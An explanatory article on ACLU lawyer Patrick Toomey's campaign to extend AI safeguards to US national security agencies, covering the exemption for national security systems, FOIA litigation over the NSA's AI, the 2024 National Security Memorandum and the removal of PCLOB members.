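# Patrick Toomey on transparency and civil liberties in national security AI

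## Patrick Toomey and the exemption for national security AI

Patrick C. Toomey is an American civil liberties lawyer and deputy director of the National Security Project at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a nonprofit that litigates and lobbies over constitutional rights. He leads the project's work on artificial intelligence, much of which concerns a gap in federal policy. Between 2022 and 2025, Congress and two presidents set rules for how government agencies may use AI, but each time they left out much of what the military and intelligence agencies do. Toomey argues that the rules should cover those uses too, because a biased or mistaken system can harm a person more there than almost anywhere else in government, and the person is less likely to find out.

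Toomey came to the subject from litigation. According to his ACLU biography, he clerked for two federal judges, worked at a New York law firm, and has since challenged surveillance programs and represented Asian American scientists whom the government wrongly investigated and prosecuted. One was Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University. Prosecutors charged Xi in 2015 over supposed technology transfers to China and dropped the case within months, and Xi then sued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Cases for Patrick Christopher Toomey* lists Toomey as counsel in that suit, *Xi v. Haugen*, and in two large surveillance cases. *ACLU v. Clapper* (2013–2018) challenged the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, and *Wikimedia Foundation v. NSA* (2015–2023) challenged the agency's searches of internet traffic.

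Suits like these often fail before a judge decides whether the surveillance was legal. A plaintiff in federal court has to show an injury, and people the government watches in secret can seldom prove it. In 2013 the Supreme Court relied on that requirement to reject a challenge to Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows warrantless collection of foreigners' communications, including those with Americans. Even if plaintiffs can show an injury, the government may invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence, and sometimes end a case altogether, by arguing that litigation would expose secrets. *Wikimedia* ended that way. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Patrick C. Toomey* page links to an essay in which Toomey and Alex Abdo urged courts to stop shielding surveillance programs like this. The ACLU had more success in *ACLU v. Clapper*,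 largely because Edward Snowden had leaked a court order that proved the collection. The ACLU could therefore show that the NSA had taken the ACLU's records, and in 2015 an appeals court held that the statute did not authorize the program.

A traveler whom an algorithm picks out for questioning has the same problem of proof. Unless someone tells the traveler that software played a part, the traveler can't challenge its use in court or anywhere else. That history helps explain Toomey's later demands for notice and for reviewers outside the agencies.

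### How the exemption works

The dispute centers on the legal category of "national security system". The statutory definition, reproduced by the federal standards agency NIST, covers any information system run by an agency or on its behalf whose function, operation or use involves intelligence activities, cryptology related to national security, command and control of military forces, or equipment integral to a weapon. It also covers systems that agencies keep under classification procedures at all times, and systems critical to directly fulfilling military or intelligence missions, except routine business systems such as payroll and logistics.

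This test depends more on what a system does than on which agency owns it. A Pentagon payroll database can fall outside the category, and a program at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the parent of the border and immigration agencies, can qualify if it involves intelligence activities. "Involves" is imprecise, and much of the argument that follows depends on how broadly officials read it.

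The exemption comes from three texts. Faiza Patel, who directs the liberty and national security program at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, explained how they work together. In *Statement of Faiza Patel*, Patel (2023) wrote that the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires agencies to compile and publish inventories of their AI uses but entirely exempts the intelligence community, a legal grouping that includes the NSA, the CIA, the FBI and the intelligence office of DHS. The Act also excuses the Defense Department from keeping inventories and lets other agencies withhold sensitive law enforcement and national security information.

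President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 10.1 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues management rules to federal agencies, to write guidance on government AI. The guidance was to set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. Where appropriate, these would include public consultation, data quality checks, work to find and reduce discrimination, notice that an agency is using AI, continuous monitoring, and human consideration and remedies for people who receive an adverse decision. A provision at the end exempted AI used as a component of a national security system from the whole section.

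Section 4.8 of Biden's executive order called for a separate memorandum on those systems within 270 days, with risk-management practices for uses that may affect the rights or safety of Americans. This led to the 2024 national security memorandum. In late 2023, though, nobody outside government knew what it would contain, and Patel complained that little about the process was public.

OMB's draft guidance, published in early November 2023, repeated the exclusions and added a waiver for systems that are not national security systems. As Patel read it, an agency's chief AI officer could waive the minimum practices for a system containing sensitive law enforcement or national security information after finding that a requirement would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Patel expected agencies to meet that standard too easily and pointed out that they would not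 have to report the waivers publicly.

### The "two-tiered approach"

On December 6, 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held a forum on AI and national security, the ninth in a series meant to prepare legislation. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 participants, most of them defense and technology executives, former officials and policy analysts. Only Toomey and Patel came from civil liberties organizations.

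In *Statement of Patrick Toomey*, Toomey (2023) called the emerging policy a "two-tiered approach", with robust safeguards for most agencies and broad exemptions for the ones whose AI is "most advanced, opaque, and consequential". He started from the premise that equal protection and due process bind every arm of government. Citing the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created, he said security agencies were using AI in decisions about whom to surveil, put on a watchlist, search and question at the border, or label a threat. These agencies had also adopted AI faster than the rest of government. The less stringent rules, which did not yet exist, would therefore cover the more serious decisions.

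Some of his examples came from records the ACLU had obtained. A 2019 presentation described Janus, an intelligence research program meant to recognize faces among "millions of subjects", from partial views and from more than half a mile away. Other documents described DHS tools, often bought from private vendors, that are supposed to detect sentiment in social media posts, flag "derogatory" information and assign risk scores. He also mentioned the NSA's own use of AI. He was dismissive of the agencies' existing safeguards. The Director of National Intelligence had issued six high-level ethical principles, including a commitment to transparency, but Toomey thought the public had seen little evidence of that transparency. The Defense Department had a new toolkit for responsible AI, but its staff did not have to use it.

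Toomey asked Congress to press the president to extend the OMB draft to the national security agencies, with legislation as a fallback. Modifications would be allowed only for particular uses and only if they were "strictly – and publicly – tailored to identified national security needs". He also noted that the commission had recommended similar protections two years before, including risk assessments for free expression, equal protection and privacy, and that the government had ignored them.

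Toomey and Patel took the argument to a wider readership on December 21 with *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations*, an article on the national security law website Just Security. They described the exemption's reach more bluntly there, arguing that it covered "significant parts" of the FBI and DHS as well as the spy agencies. They also made a stronger case about whether the tools work. The DHS inspector general found in 2017 that five pilot programs for monitoring social media had not measured their own effectiveness, and other internal reviews judged such programs to be of questionable or "no value". Toomey and Patel called for an independent body like the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which reviews counterterrorism programs. Patel had proposed something similar at the forum, while Toomey, in his own statement there, had asked only for "robust oversight"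 without naming an institution.

The evidence establishes that security agencies use unproven tools on people in the United States, but there is less evidence about the exemption itself. The six false arrests that the Just Security article cites came from police use of facial recognition, and several of the DHS programs might never have qualified as national security systems. The order was only weeks old, so nobody could yet identify anyone the exemption had harmed. Toomey and Patel conceded that little public information was available about these systems, which they treated as part of the problem.

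### A worked example: the Automated Targeting System

Toomey's most fully developed example is the Automated Targeting System, which DHS uses to pick out people for closer scrutiny. By his account, it applies secret rules to biographic and other data to assess whether a person poses a "threat" to national security. This assessment can lead to long detention at the border, an intrusive search, or a visa refusal without explanation. Other DHS programs use the system to evaluate applicants for immigration benefits, look for fraud, and find naturalized citizens whose citizenship the government might try to revoke.

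Toomey complained that outsiders could not check any of this. DHS had released no information on how the system makes its predictions and no data on how often they are right, and the people it flagged received no notice. He also suspected that the input data was biased. It may include terrorism watchlists, some of which consist predominantly or disproportionately of Muslims, and a system that treats a listing as a sign of danger will reproduce that skew in its results.

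The OMB draft counted risk assessments of people entering the country as affecting rights. If the draft and the practices Biden had ordered had applied in full to the targeting system, DHS would have had to list the system in a public inventory. Before deploying it, the department would have had to assess its impact, including whether it flagged Muslim travelers more often than the facts warranted, and mitigate the risks. Travelers would have learned that AI had played a part, and someone refused a visa or held for hours could have asked a human to reconsider.

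If DHS classed the system as a national security system, all four would no longer apply, and any replacements would depend on the separate memorandum. The chief AI officer, who was to oversee evaluations under the draft, would also lose jurisdiction. Some of the existing documentation might be lost too. Toomey based his description partly on a privacy impact assessment that DHS published in 2017, and Patel noted that the government does not require such notices for many national security systems.

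DHS has not necessarily classed the system that way, and Toomey did not claim that it had. The definition leaves room for argument, because checking visa applicants and arriving passengers looks like ordinary border enforcement, while assessing threats against terrorism watchlists looks much more like intelligence. That uncertainty is a drawback of a categorical exemption, since so much depends on a label that outsiders may have no way to contest.

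### The case for the exemption

Most of the forum was about topics other than civil liberties. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks*, framed the afternoon around keeping the American lead over China. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks*, identified three areas of consensus, which did not include civil liberties: US leadership, more investment in defense AI, and Chinese competition.

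The plainest defense of the exemption came from Brandon Tseng, president of Shield AI, which builds software to fly drones and fighter jets without a pilot. In *Brandon Tseng's statement for U.S. Senate Artificial Intelligence Insight Forum* (2023), he called the order's national security exemptions "a wise step" and asked Congress to copy them, so that the law would separate consumer-facing AI from AI built for the military. He argued that China was moving fast and that America's enemies had no scruples about guardrails. He added that the Defense Department already had more guidance than any other agency, including a directive that requires human judgment over the use of force. Alex Karp, chief executive of the data company Palantir, argued more generally in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023) that "no single standard can credibly account for all contexts". Eric Schmidt, the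 technology investor who had led the commission whose report Toomey was quoting, warned in *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security* that the armed forces could lose their technical advantage within a decade unless they adopted AI faster.

The need for speed has some force as an argument against Toomey's proposal, but not much. An impact assessment before deployment takes time. Yet Jack Shanahan, the retired general who set up the Pentagon's first two organizations for fielding AI, insisted that the country "cannot afford to slow down" and also saw "no inherent contradiction" between moving quickly and testing systems properly (*Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan*, 2023). He was referring to test and evaluation, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and the principles of responsible AI. He did not discuss notice and appeals for travelers,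 so his testimony supports only the technical half of what Toomey wanted.

The Chinese threat is far more relevant to fighter jets than to visa screening. Tseng's examples all came from the battlefield, while Toomey's main concern was AI that affects people in the United States. If the exemption covered only what Tseng described, the two might have had little to disagree about. But Toomey's proposal covers more than his examples. Under the OMB draft he wanted to extend, AI that controls vehicles or physical movement counted as affecting rights or safety, which on its face includes Shield AI's aircraft. The "narrow" exceptions would therefore have to be rather wide for weapons, and he does not specify how wide in his statement. Karp's objection to uniform standards is also relevant, but it is an argument for rules suited to each sector, and he wanted human oversight reaffirmed in national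 security to protect privacy and civil liberties.

Secrecy is the harder problem, and the executives hardly raised it. Schmidt came closest when he said some safety tests are too dangerous to publish, but he was talking about what powerful models might help an attacker do. For Toomey's proposals, the worry is that a smuggler who knows which travel patterns trigger a search will travel differently, and that a suspect who receives notice will be more careful. Most of his baseline could be kept without helping the smuggler, since an inventory entry can disclose that a system exists and what it is for without disclosing its rules, and an internal impact assessment isn't published. An exception to notifying a particular suspect does seem justified, at least for a time, but then someone must have the authority to grant it. The OMB draft let each agency's own AI officer grant waivers and kept them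 from the public. An exception on those terms could end up as wide as the exemption it replaced, which is a reason to take the demand for an outside reviewer seriously.

### The civilian rules since 2025

OMB finished its guidance, memo M-24-10, in March 2024 and included the exemption. Donald Trump revoked Order 14110 on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, and had OMB rewrite the guidance. The new OMB director's memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), rescinded the Biden version on April 3.

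*New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, found that requirements for testing, impact assessments, monitoring and human intervention had all carried over, though some uses were no longer presumed to need them. The safeguards now apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies had a year to document their compliance. The table compares the 2023 plans with the rules that replaced them.

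| Safeguard | Biden's order and the OMB draft, 2023 | OMB guidance, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public inventory | Required, except for defense and intelligence | Required every year, with the same exceptions |
| Impact assessment before deployment | Required | Required, with an independent reviewer from inside the agency |
| Notice that an agency is using AI | Among the minimum practices | Not among the seven minimum practices |
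| Human review of adverse decisions | Human consideration and remedies | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate" |
| Waivers | No public reporting, according to Patel | Agencies publish a summary and justification, as far as law and policy allow |
| National security systems | Exempt | Exempt |

The change on waivers addresses one of Patel's objections. But the loss of notice weakens the right to appeal, which is of little use to someone who does not know about the AI-assisted decision.

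Vought kept the exemption. He excluded AI used as a component of a national security system, released the intelligence community from the minimum practices while encouraging it to follow them, and left both intelligence and defense out of the inventories. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) excepted the same two groups. *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, shows that the companion memo on buying AI has a matching exemption for national security systems. Vought referred agencies to existing policies for the rules on those systems, including the intelligence community's ethical principles, in which Toomey had found little transparency. The 2026 memorandum has also applied to national security systems since June 2026.

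The new guidance has mixed results for the Automated Targeting System, even if DHS treats the system as an ordinary civilian one. Risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking to enter the country are presumptively high-impact. The 2023 draft, as Toomey described it, referred more broadly to individuals entering the United States, so a returning citizen now has to rely on the separate category for law enforcement risk assessments or on the general definition. DHS could also argue that an officer, not the software, supplied the principal basis for a search, but it would have to do so in writing.

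The 2025 guidance's definition of AI excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". Toomey described the targeting system as running on secret rule sets. If officials wrote all of those rules by hand, the safeguards do not apply, whether or not anyone calls the system a national security system. If a model learned some of the rules from data, that part is covered. DHS has published too little for an outsider to tell which is the case.

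## The records requests and the lawsuit over the NSA's use of AI

Under the exemption, intelligence agencies do not have to publish an inventory of their AI, but they are still subject to the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Anyone can request federal records under FOIA and sue an agency that refuses, although the law lets intelligence agencies withhold a great deal. The ACLU was using FOIA to ask about AI more than two years before the Senate forum.

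The National Security Commission on AI prompted the first request with its final report, published on March 1, 2021, which called for "ubiquitous AI integration in each stage of the intelligence cycle" by 2025. On March 26, the ACLU sent its *FOIA Request Concerning Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) to nine agencies and offices, including the NSA, the CIA, the FBI and DHS. It covered ten categories of records created since January 2018, including error rates, vendors' marketing material, legal analysis, and policies on using AI to pick targets for lethal force.

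The ACLU defined AI to include any algorithm or statistical method that uses data to replace or aid human decisions. This definition covers the Automated Targeting System, which the ACLU named, even if officials wrote all of its rules by hand. The ACLU also asked whether investigators leave AI out of their files, or treat its output as a "tip" or as information from a "confidential informant", since a defendant who reads that a case began with a tip has no reason to ask about software.

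Toomey (2021) explained the request to the public in *The Government is Racing to Deploy AI*. He complained, as he later did to the Senate, that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, had promised transparency in 2020 and had "almost nothing to show for it". He also faulted the commission for putting immediate deployment ahead of the safeguards it recommended. In Axios' *ACLU to FOIA information about national security uses of AI*, he singled out vetting and screening at agencies like DHS, and tools that analyze voice, data and video.

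It isn't clear what the agencies sent back, if anything. The ACLU does not appear to have published any records from this request, and three years later it was still complaining that the public knew little about how these systems affected Americans.

### The 2024 request

On March 7, 2024, the ACLU tried again with a narrower request, *Request Under Freedom of Information Act* (2024), which concerned only the NSA. The ACLU sent it to the NSA, ODNI and the Defense Department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG). Much of it named documents that officials had already discussed in public, which made it harder for the agencies to give a common answer in intelligence cases, that they can neither confirm nor deny having a record.

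The ACLU first asked for the report of a joint evaluation of the NSA's AI by the inspectors general of the Defense Department and the NSA. Inspectors general are internal watchdogs with some independence from the agencies they examine. The Defense Department's inspector general began an evaluation alone in August 2020, then ended it and started over with the NSA's inspector general a year later, for reasons the ACLU called unclear. The two offices finished the joint evaluation on October 17, 2022 and classified the report.

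NSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2023) includes a short public summary of the report. The inspectors general found that the NSA had taken steps to integrate AI into signals intelligence, the interception of communications and other electronic signals. They also found that it needed to improve its inventory of AI capabilities and its requirements for documenting AI tools. They made two recommendations to the NSA and one to the Defense Department. Nothing in the summary concerns privacy or civil liberties, so the full report may have little on the questions Toomey cares about most. But the gap in the inventory matters for those questions, since an agency without a full list of its AI tools can't be sure it has checked them all for bias.

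The ACLU also requested every plan, study and inventory of the NSA's AI since January 2023. One example it gave was a roadmap for the "cyber adoption" of AI, which Congress had required and which had to identify systems already in use. The others were an AI roadmap, a five-year plan and a 60-day study of generative AI, all of which NSA leaders had mentioned. These may not all be separate documents, because General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, described the 60-day study as work toward a roadmap, according to the government technology outlet MeriTalk.

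The final category was every assessment since January 2022 of the risks that the NSA's AI posed to privacy, civil liberties or civil rights. It was the closest to Toomey's argument but the least certain to yield anything, because the ACLU could not point to a particular document and FOIA covers only existing records. Even so, it would be revealing if the NSA admitted that it had never assessed a tool.

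### From request to lawsuit

FOIA ordinarily gives an agency twenty working days to respond, plus ten more in "unusual circumstances". A requester can ask for faster treatment by showing a "compelling need". An organization that mainly disseminates information must show an urgency to inform the public about government activity. The ACLU pointed to the debate in Congress and to the national security memorandum the Biden administration was then drafting. If the records came out after the president signed the memorandum, they could no longer influence the rules.

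In the ACLU's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024), Toomey and his co-counsel wrote that the NSA and ODNI both refused on March 15 to expedite the request. The ACLU appealed six days later. The NSA rejected the appeal on April 12, and ODNI had not yet decided. DoD OIG put the request in its expedited queue but warned that it might miss the deadline. By April 25, more than thirty working days after the request, none of the three had released a record or explained why it was withholding any.

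When an agency misses the deadline, the requester can sue without waiting for a response, though the agency does not automatically have to release any records. The ACLU sued that day. Toomey signed the complaint, No. 24-cv-3147 in the Southern District of New York, with a lawyer from the New York Civil Liberties Union. They asked the court to order a thorough search and the immediate processing and release of the records, and to stop the agencies from charging fees.

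Toomey linked the lawsuit to the national security exemptions, which he told the government technology site FedScoop could keep some of the riskiest uses of AI hidden from the public. The White House had just expanded what civilian agencies must include in their public AI inventories. In the same article, *ACLU seeks AI records from NSA, Defense Department in new lawsuit*, he said he hoped the coming memorandum would incorporate the transparency principles the agencies had already endorsed.

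### Known and suspected uses

In 2024, most of what the public knew about the NSA's AI came from the agency's officials. The ACLU's complaint cites their descriptions of "speaker identification", "human language processing" and the monitoring of US networks. The 2024 request adds speech-to-text, the summarizing of raw intelligence and the detection of threats to critical infrastructure. In an article accompanying the suit, Toomey and Shaiba Rather, then an ACLU fellow, added that the NSA uses AI to monitor its own analysts at work, and wrote that these uses were, "unfortunately", "about all we know".

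In the complaint, the ACLU describes the more alarming uses of AI only as things the NSA "may" be doing. These include automating decisions about whom to target for surveillance, identifying people from their voiceprints or metadata, and mining large datasets for sensitive information, including about people in the United States. The ACLU was also more careful than it had been in its request seven weeks earlier, where it wrote that the government "is using AI" to help determine whom it surveils and whom it puts on watchlists. In the complaint, it wrote that the government "is seeking to use AI" for these purposes. It based both versions on the commission's 2021 report.

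Known and suspected uses sometimes overlap. Speaker identification is an acknowledged use, and identifying someone by a voiceprint is much the same technique. It remains unknown whose voices the NSA compares, how often the software picks the wrong person, and what happens to that person next. On its page about the lawsuit, ACLU (2024) describes a worst case in which the NSA passes a bad tip to the FBI or DHS and someone ends up on a watchlist or under arrest. The ACLU gives no example of this, but the agencies disclose so little that the lack of one is weak evidence either way.

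The NSA's use of AI to mine bulk data has since become somewhat less speculative. In September 2026 David Imbordino, head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, told a conference that the agency was looking at how AI could help it "triage so much more" of what it collects. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) reports that he expected analysts would soon use AI to evaluate disparate information much faster than current methods allow. He was describing plans more than current practice, and did not say how the agency would treat Americans' communications in that data.

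### What has come out since

The most concrete change is that at least part of the joint evaluation, the first item on the ACLU's list, is now public. In April 2024 the ACLU complained that the public had never seen it, even in redacted form. By September 2026, the web page for DoD OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) still described the report as classified but offered a copy in the office's FOIA reading room. According to DoD OIG's *FOIA Reading Room*, the office keeps records there that it has released under the act and that other people have requested or are likely to request. The report's page does not give the copy's release date, its recipient or the extent of the redactions. The ACLU's lawsuit is a likely cause of the release, but this has not been established.

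In *Parties* (2025), published on June 19, the legal news service Mealey's reported on two lawsuits, in separate courts, over AI use by the Defense Department and the NSA. According to Mealey's, the parties had told the courts that they were negotiating the requests or that the agencies had begun to produce records. The description fits the ACLU's case. If that case was one of the two, the agencies were still responding to the records requests fourteen months after the ACLU sued and eight months after President Biden issued the 2024 memorandum.

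No ruling appears to have been published on whether the NSA may withhold its roadmaps or its civil liberties assessments, and the documents don't appear to have been published either. The ACLU's case page lists the suit as "ongoing", but the ACLU last updated it on May 13, 2024. An ending without a ruling is quite possible. The ACLU settled an earlier suit against the NSA, over opinions of the secret surveillance court, after the government made additional searches and agreed to pay $9,500 in fees and costs (Haska and Molina, 2023). The court dismissed that case ten days before the ACLU filed the one about AI.

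### Why the government usually wins

FOIA has nine exemptions, and agencies rely mostly on three of them in intelligence cases. Exemption 1 covers properly classified records. Exemption 3 covers records that another statute protects. The NSA has an unusually strong statute of this kind, the National Security Agency Act of 1959, under which no law requires it to disclose its functions or activities. An agency that relies on Exemption 1 has to explain how disclosure could damage national security, but under the 1959 act the NSA only has to show that the record concerns its activities. Exemption 5 protects legal advice and internal deliberation.

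The NSA had not explained its position on the AI records when the ACLU sued. The usual argument for secrecy is that details that seem harmless separately can help an adversary who combines them. A foreign official who learned which languages the NSA's software transcribes badly could switch to one of them. A roadmap could also help an adversary because it largely lists what an agency cannot yet do. Judges seldom feel able to second-guess such predictions of harm, and they generally accept an agency's sworn declaration if its reasoning is logical and plausible.

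In *Turse v. DOD*, for example, a case about a US drone strike in Somalia, the judge found that the Defense Department had adequately described why the records were classified and what harm disclosure would do (Mulvey, 2025, *Court opinions issued Feb. 24, 2024*). The judge rejected the requester's suspicion that officials had classified the records for a prohibited purpose because there was no evidence for it, and such evidence is hard to get when the agency holds the records.

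The closest precedent to the AI suit is also unfavorable. *ACLU v. NSA* (Choi, Weeks and Hibbard, 2017) describes an earlier FOIA case. The ACLU lost that case on appeal in 2019, when the Second Circuit upheld the government's use of all three exemptions for intelligence and legal documents. The Second Circuit's decisions bind the Southern District of New York. The agencies still released some documents during the earlier case.

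Courts don't always defer to agencies, mostly when the agency has explained itself poorly. Law360's *DOD Must Explain FOIA Exemption In AI Usage Case, Judge Says* (2024) reports that in September 2024 a federal judge in Washington found that the Defense Department had not adequately justified withholding from a journalist 5,000 pages about its use of AI. But the department had relied on an exemption for critical infrastructure, not on classification, and the judge let it try again.

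The government's argument is much stronger for the roadmaps than for the civil liberties assessments. FOIA requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the secret parts of a record, and a rule that an analyst must check a voice match before acting on it reveals little about how the matching works. The Justice Department's inspector general published comparable material in *Audit of the DEA’s and FBI’s Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Congress had required in the defense act for fiscal 2023. The NSA's inspector general did an AI audit under the same act, but its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) gives the findings in a single sentence: governance was "still evolving" and the agency could strengthen its oversight. That is very little detail, although the NSA's work is more sensitive than much of what the FBI does and may justify heavier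 redaction.

### What a records request can achieve

One success was the Janus documents, which the ACLU obtained through earlier litigation. Toomey could use the government's own presentation to describe the face recognition program's goals in his Senate statement, and a senator could ask about Janus by name. But Toomey drew only research goals from the presentation, not a record of whom agencies had used the software on or how often it was wrong.

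A FOIA lawsuit also forced the government to release evidence of illegality, with help from Edward Snowden's leaks. In May 2011 the ACLU sued for records on the government's interpretation of Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the provision behind the bulk collection of phone records. On September 10, 2013, under an agreement in that suit, the government declassified 14 documents about legal violations in the NSA's spying (ACLU, 2013). This came more than two years after the ACLU sued, but only three months after Snowden's disclosures had made much of the secrecy pointless. There has been no comparable leak about the NSA's AI.

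Delays in releasing records do more damage with AI than with most subjects because the technology changes quickly. In early 2024, the ACLU asked for plans that the NSA had drawn up when generative AI was new. By the summer of 2026, the agency's deputy director was saying it wanted access to a wide range of models from the leading AI companies. A roadmap from 2023 would still show what safeguards the agency had in mind when it started, but would be a poor guide to the tools in use now. To get more recent records, the ACLU would need to file another request and probably sue again.

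Records requests can inform a debate about policy, which is mainly what the ACLU wanted in 2024, but even a complete release would not notify a particular traveler or suspect that software had singled them out. Requests also depend on outsiders, who have to guess what records exist and then sue for them. Toomey later proposed requiring the agencies to review their AI records for declassification without waiting for a request.

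## The 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI: what Toomey asked for and what it did

Toomey and Faiza Patel proposed the declassification reviews in April 2024, in the first of two articles they wrote for Just Security. The White House was then drafting the memorandum on national security AI, and Toomey and Patel hoped to influence it. Their April 4 article discussed what the agencies should tell the public, and their April 26 article discussed who should check the agencies' work.

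### Four steps toward transparency

In Just Security's *Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, Toomey and Patel accepted that parts of these systems might have to stay secret. They wanted the OMB guidance to be the baseline, with adjustments for classified information, as Toomey had at the Senate forum.

They began with the definition of a national security system, which they thought could cover uses from military targeting to immigration enforcement. They asked for a narrow reading, written criteria, and public examples of what does and does not qualify, especially at the FBI and DHS, where intelligence work overlaps with ordinary policing and border control. Such examples might have settled whether the Automated Targeting System is a national security system.

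Next, each agency would compile an inventory of the AI it considered part of a national security system. Each entry would describe the system's purpose, training data, inputs, outputs and risks to civil rights, and disclose whether the agency also used it for law enforcement or immigration. The agency would also have to document why the system qualified as part of a national security system. OMB would review that reasoning for unclassified systems, ODNI for classified intelligence systems and the Defense Department for classified military ones. Any system that failed the review would come under the OMB guidance. Some reviewers would be fairly close to the systems they reviewed, since the NSA, for example, is part of the Defense Department.

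The third step was mandatory declassification review. Agencies would publish their inventories, impact assessments, studies of effectiveness, policies and legal memos for unclassified systems. For classified systems, they would have to review the same kinds of documents and release what they could. If the redactions made a document unintelligible, the agency would write a public summary.

The precedent came from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on government surveillance in secret. The attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence must review the court's significant opinions and release them to the "greatest extent practicable". A released opinion typically describes a surveillance program, reports any violations of the rules, and analyzes whether the program is lawful. Officials redact some operational details but have declassified many others. Toomey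 and Patel argued that if the government could disclose this much about surveillance programs, it could do the same for AI.

The comparison is persuasive about secrecy, because a surveillance program is at least as sensitive as most AI tools. It is less persuasive about candor, because judges have little reason to soften their opinions, whereas an agency might soften its own impact assessment if it knew the public might read it.

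Finally, each agency would publish an annual report on its national security AI, including error rates and statistics on how many people in the United States the systems affect. The Director of National Intelligence already publishes yearly figures on surveillance orders and the people they affect. The agencies' existing privacy notices were a poor substitute. For example, the FBI used AI to score incoming tips, but its privacy assessment for that system did not mention AI.

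### The proposed oversight authority

Toomey and Patel doubted that the agencies' own civil liberties offices would enforce any of this, because agency leaders often sideline those offices. In Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, they asked Congress to expand PCLOB or create a similar body.

PCLOB had reviewed the NSA's collection of phone records and the Section 702 program, and Toomey and Patel credited it with informing the public about both. But its mandate covers only counterterrorism, so it could miss AI used against racial justice protesters or in counterintelligence programs aimed at Chinese Americans, a concern Toomey knew from representing Xiaoxing Xi. It was also tiny, with a 2023 budget of $12.3 million and 25 staff, only one of whom it identified as a technologist. The DHS inspector general, who covers a wider range of issues but only one department,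 had $214.9 million. Of PCLOB's five members, only the chair worked full time.

The new authority would cover all AI in national security systems, including military ones, and its mandate would explicitly include civil rights. Its members would all work full time, and their qualifications would include expertise in machine learning. They would have access to training data, tests and the models themselves, and could subpoena vendors' records through the attorney general. Each agency would have to notify the authority of every existing or proposed system, so the authority would not have to rely on leaks or guesswork to find them.

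If the need for a system did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks to people's rights, the authority could recommend that the agency stop using it. The agency could refuse, so the authority's influence would depend largely on publicity. Toomey and Patel therefore wanted to require the authority to seek declassification of its own reports. Critics, including a member of PCLOB, had faulted PCLOB for failing to do this with its report on an NSA program called XKeyscore. Toomey and Patel also stressed that an overseer could not replace notice and remedies for individuals.

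### What happened to PCLOB

In January 2025, the new Trump administration fired PCLOB's three Democratic members. That left Beth Williams, a Republican, as the only active member, according to Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*, an interview with one of the three. The board therefore lacked a quorum.

Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten sued in February. Sharon Bradford Franklin, the third dismissed member, did not join them, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, a federal judge ruled on May 21 that Congress had made PCLOB independent and had implicitly protected its members from removal without cause. He ordered the board to reinstate both plaintiffs. On July 1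 the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended that order. It thought the government would probably win because the president can remove such officers unless a statute clearly limits that power, and PCLOB's statute does not.

The appeals court then waited for the Supreme Court to decide *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission. On June 29, 2026, the justices ruled that presidents may fire members of independent agencies at will, as reported in Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*. On November 13, the Brennan Center's *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) still urged the court to side with PCLOB's members. Four days later, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reported that an appeals panel was considering removals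 at two obscure boards, one of which was probably PCLOB.

All this undermines the proposal's most important feature, independence. Toomey and Patel endorsed PCLOB's six-year terms but did not propose a rule against firing its members. An explicit rule might have helped in 2025, since the appeals court relied on the lack of one. After *Slaughter*, such a rule would probably be unconstitutional. Congress could still give an oversight body more staff and better access to AI systems, but a president who disliked its work could fire its members again. Because the body would only inspect and recommend, Congress might instead put it in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office, though it would then have to get classified records from agencies that answer to the president.

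### What the memorandum and the Framework required

In October 2024, PCLOB still had its members and was examining national security AI within its counterterrorism mandate. On October 24, President Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Much of it concerns American competitiveness: computing power, skilled immigration, faster procurement, and protecting AI companies from spies. Section 4.2 deals with the risks of the government's own AI and leaves most of the detail to the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), issued with the memorandum.

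The Framework applies to AI used as a component of a national security system. Every federal use of AI was to fall under either the Framework or the civilian rules in the OMB guidance, so none would be left without rules.

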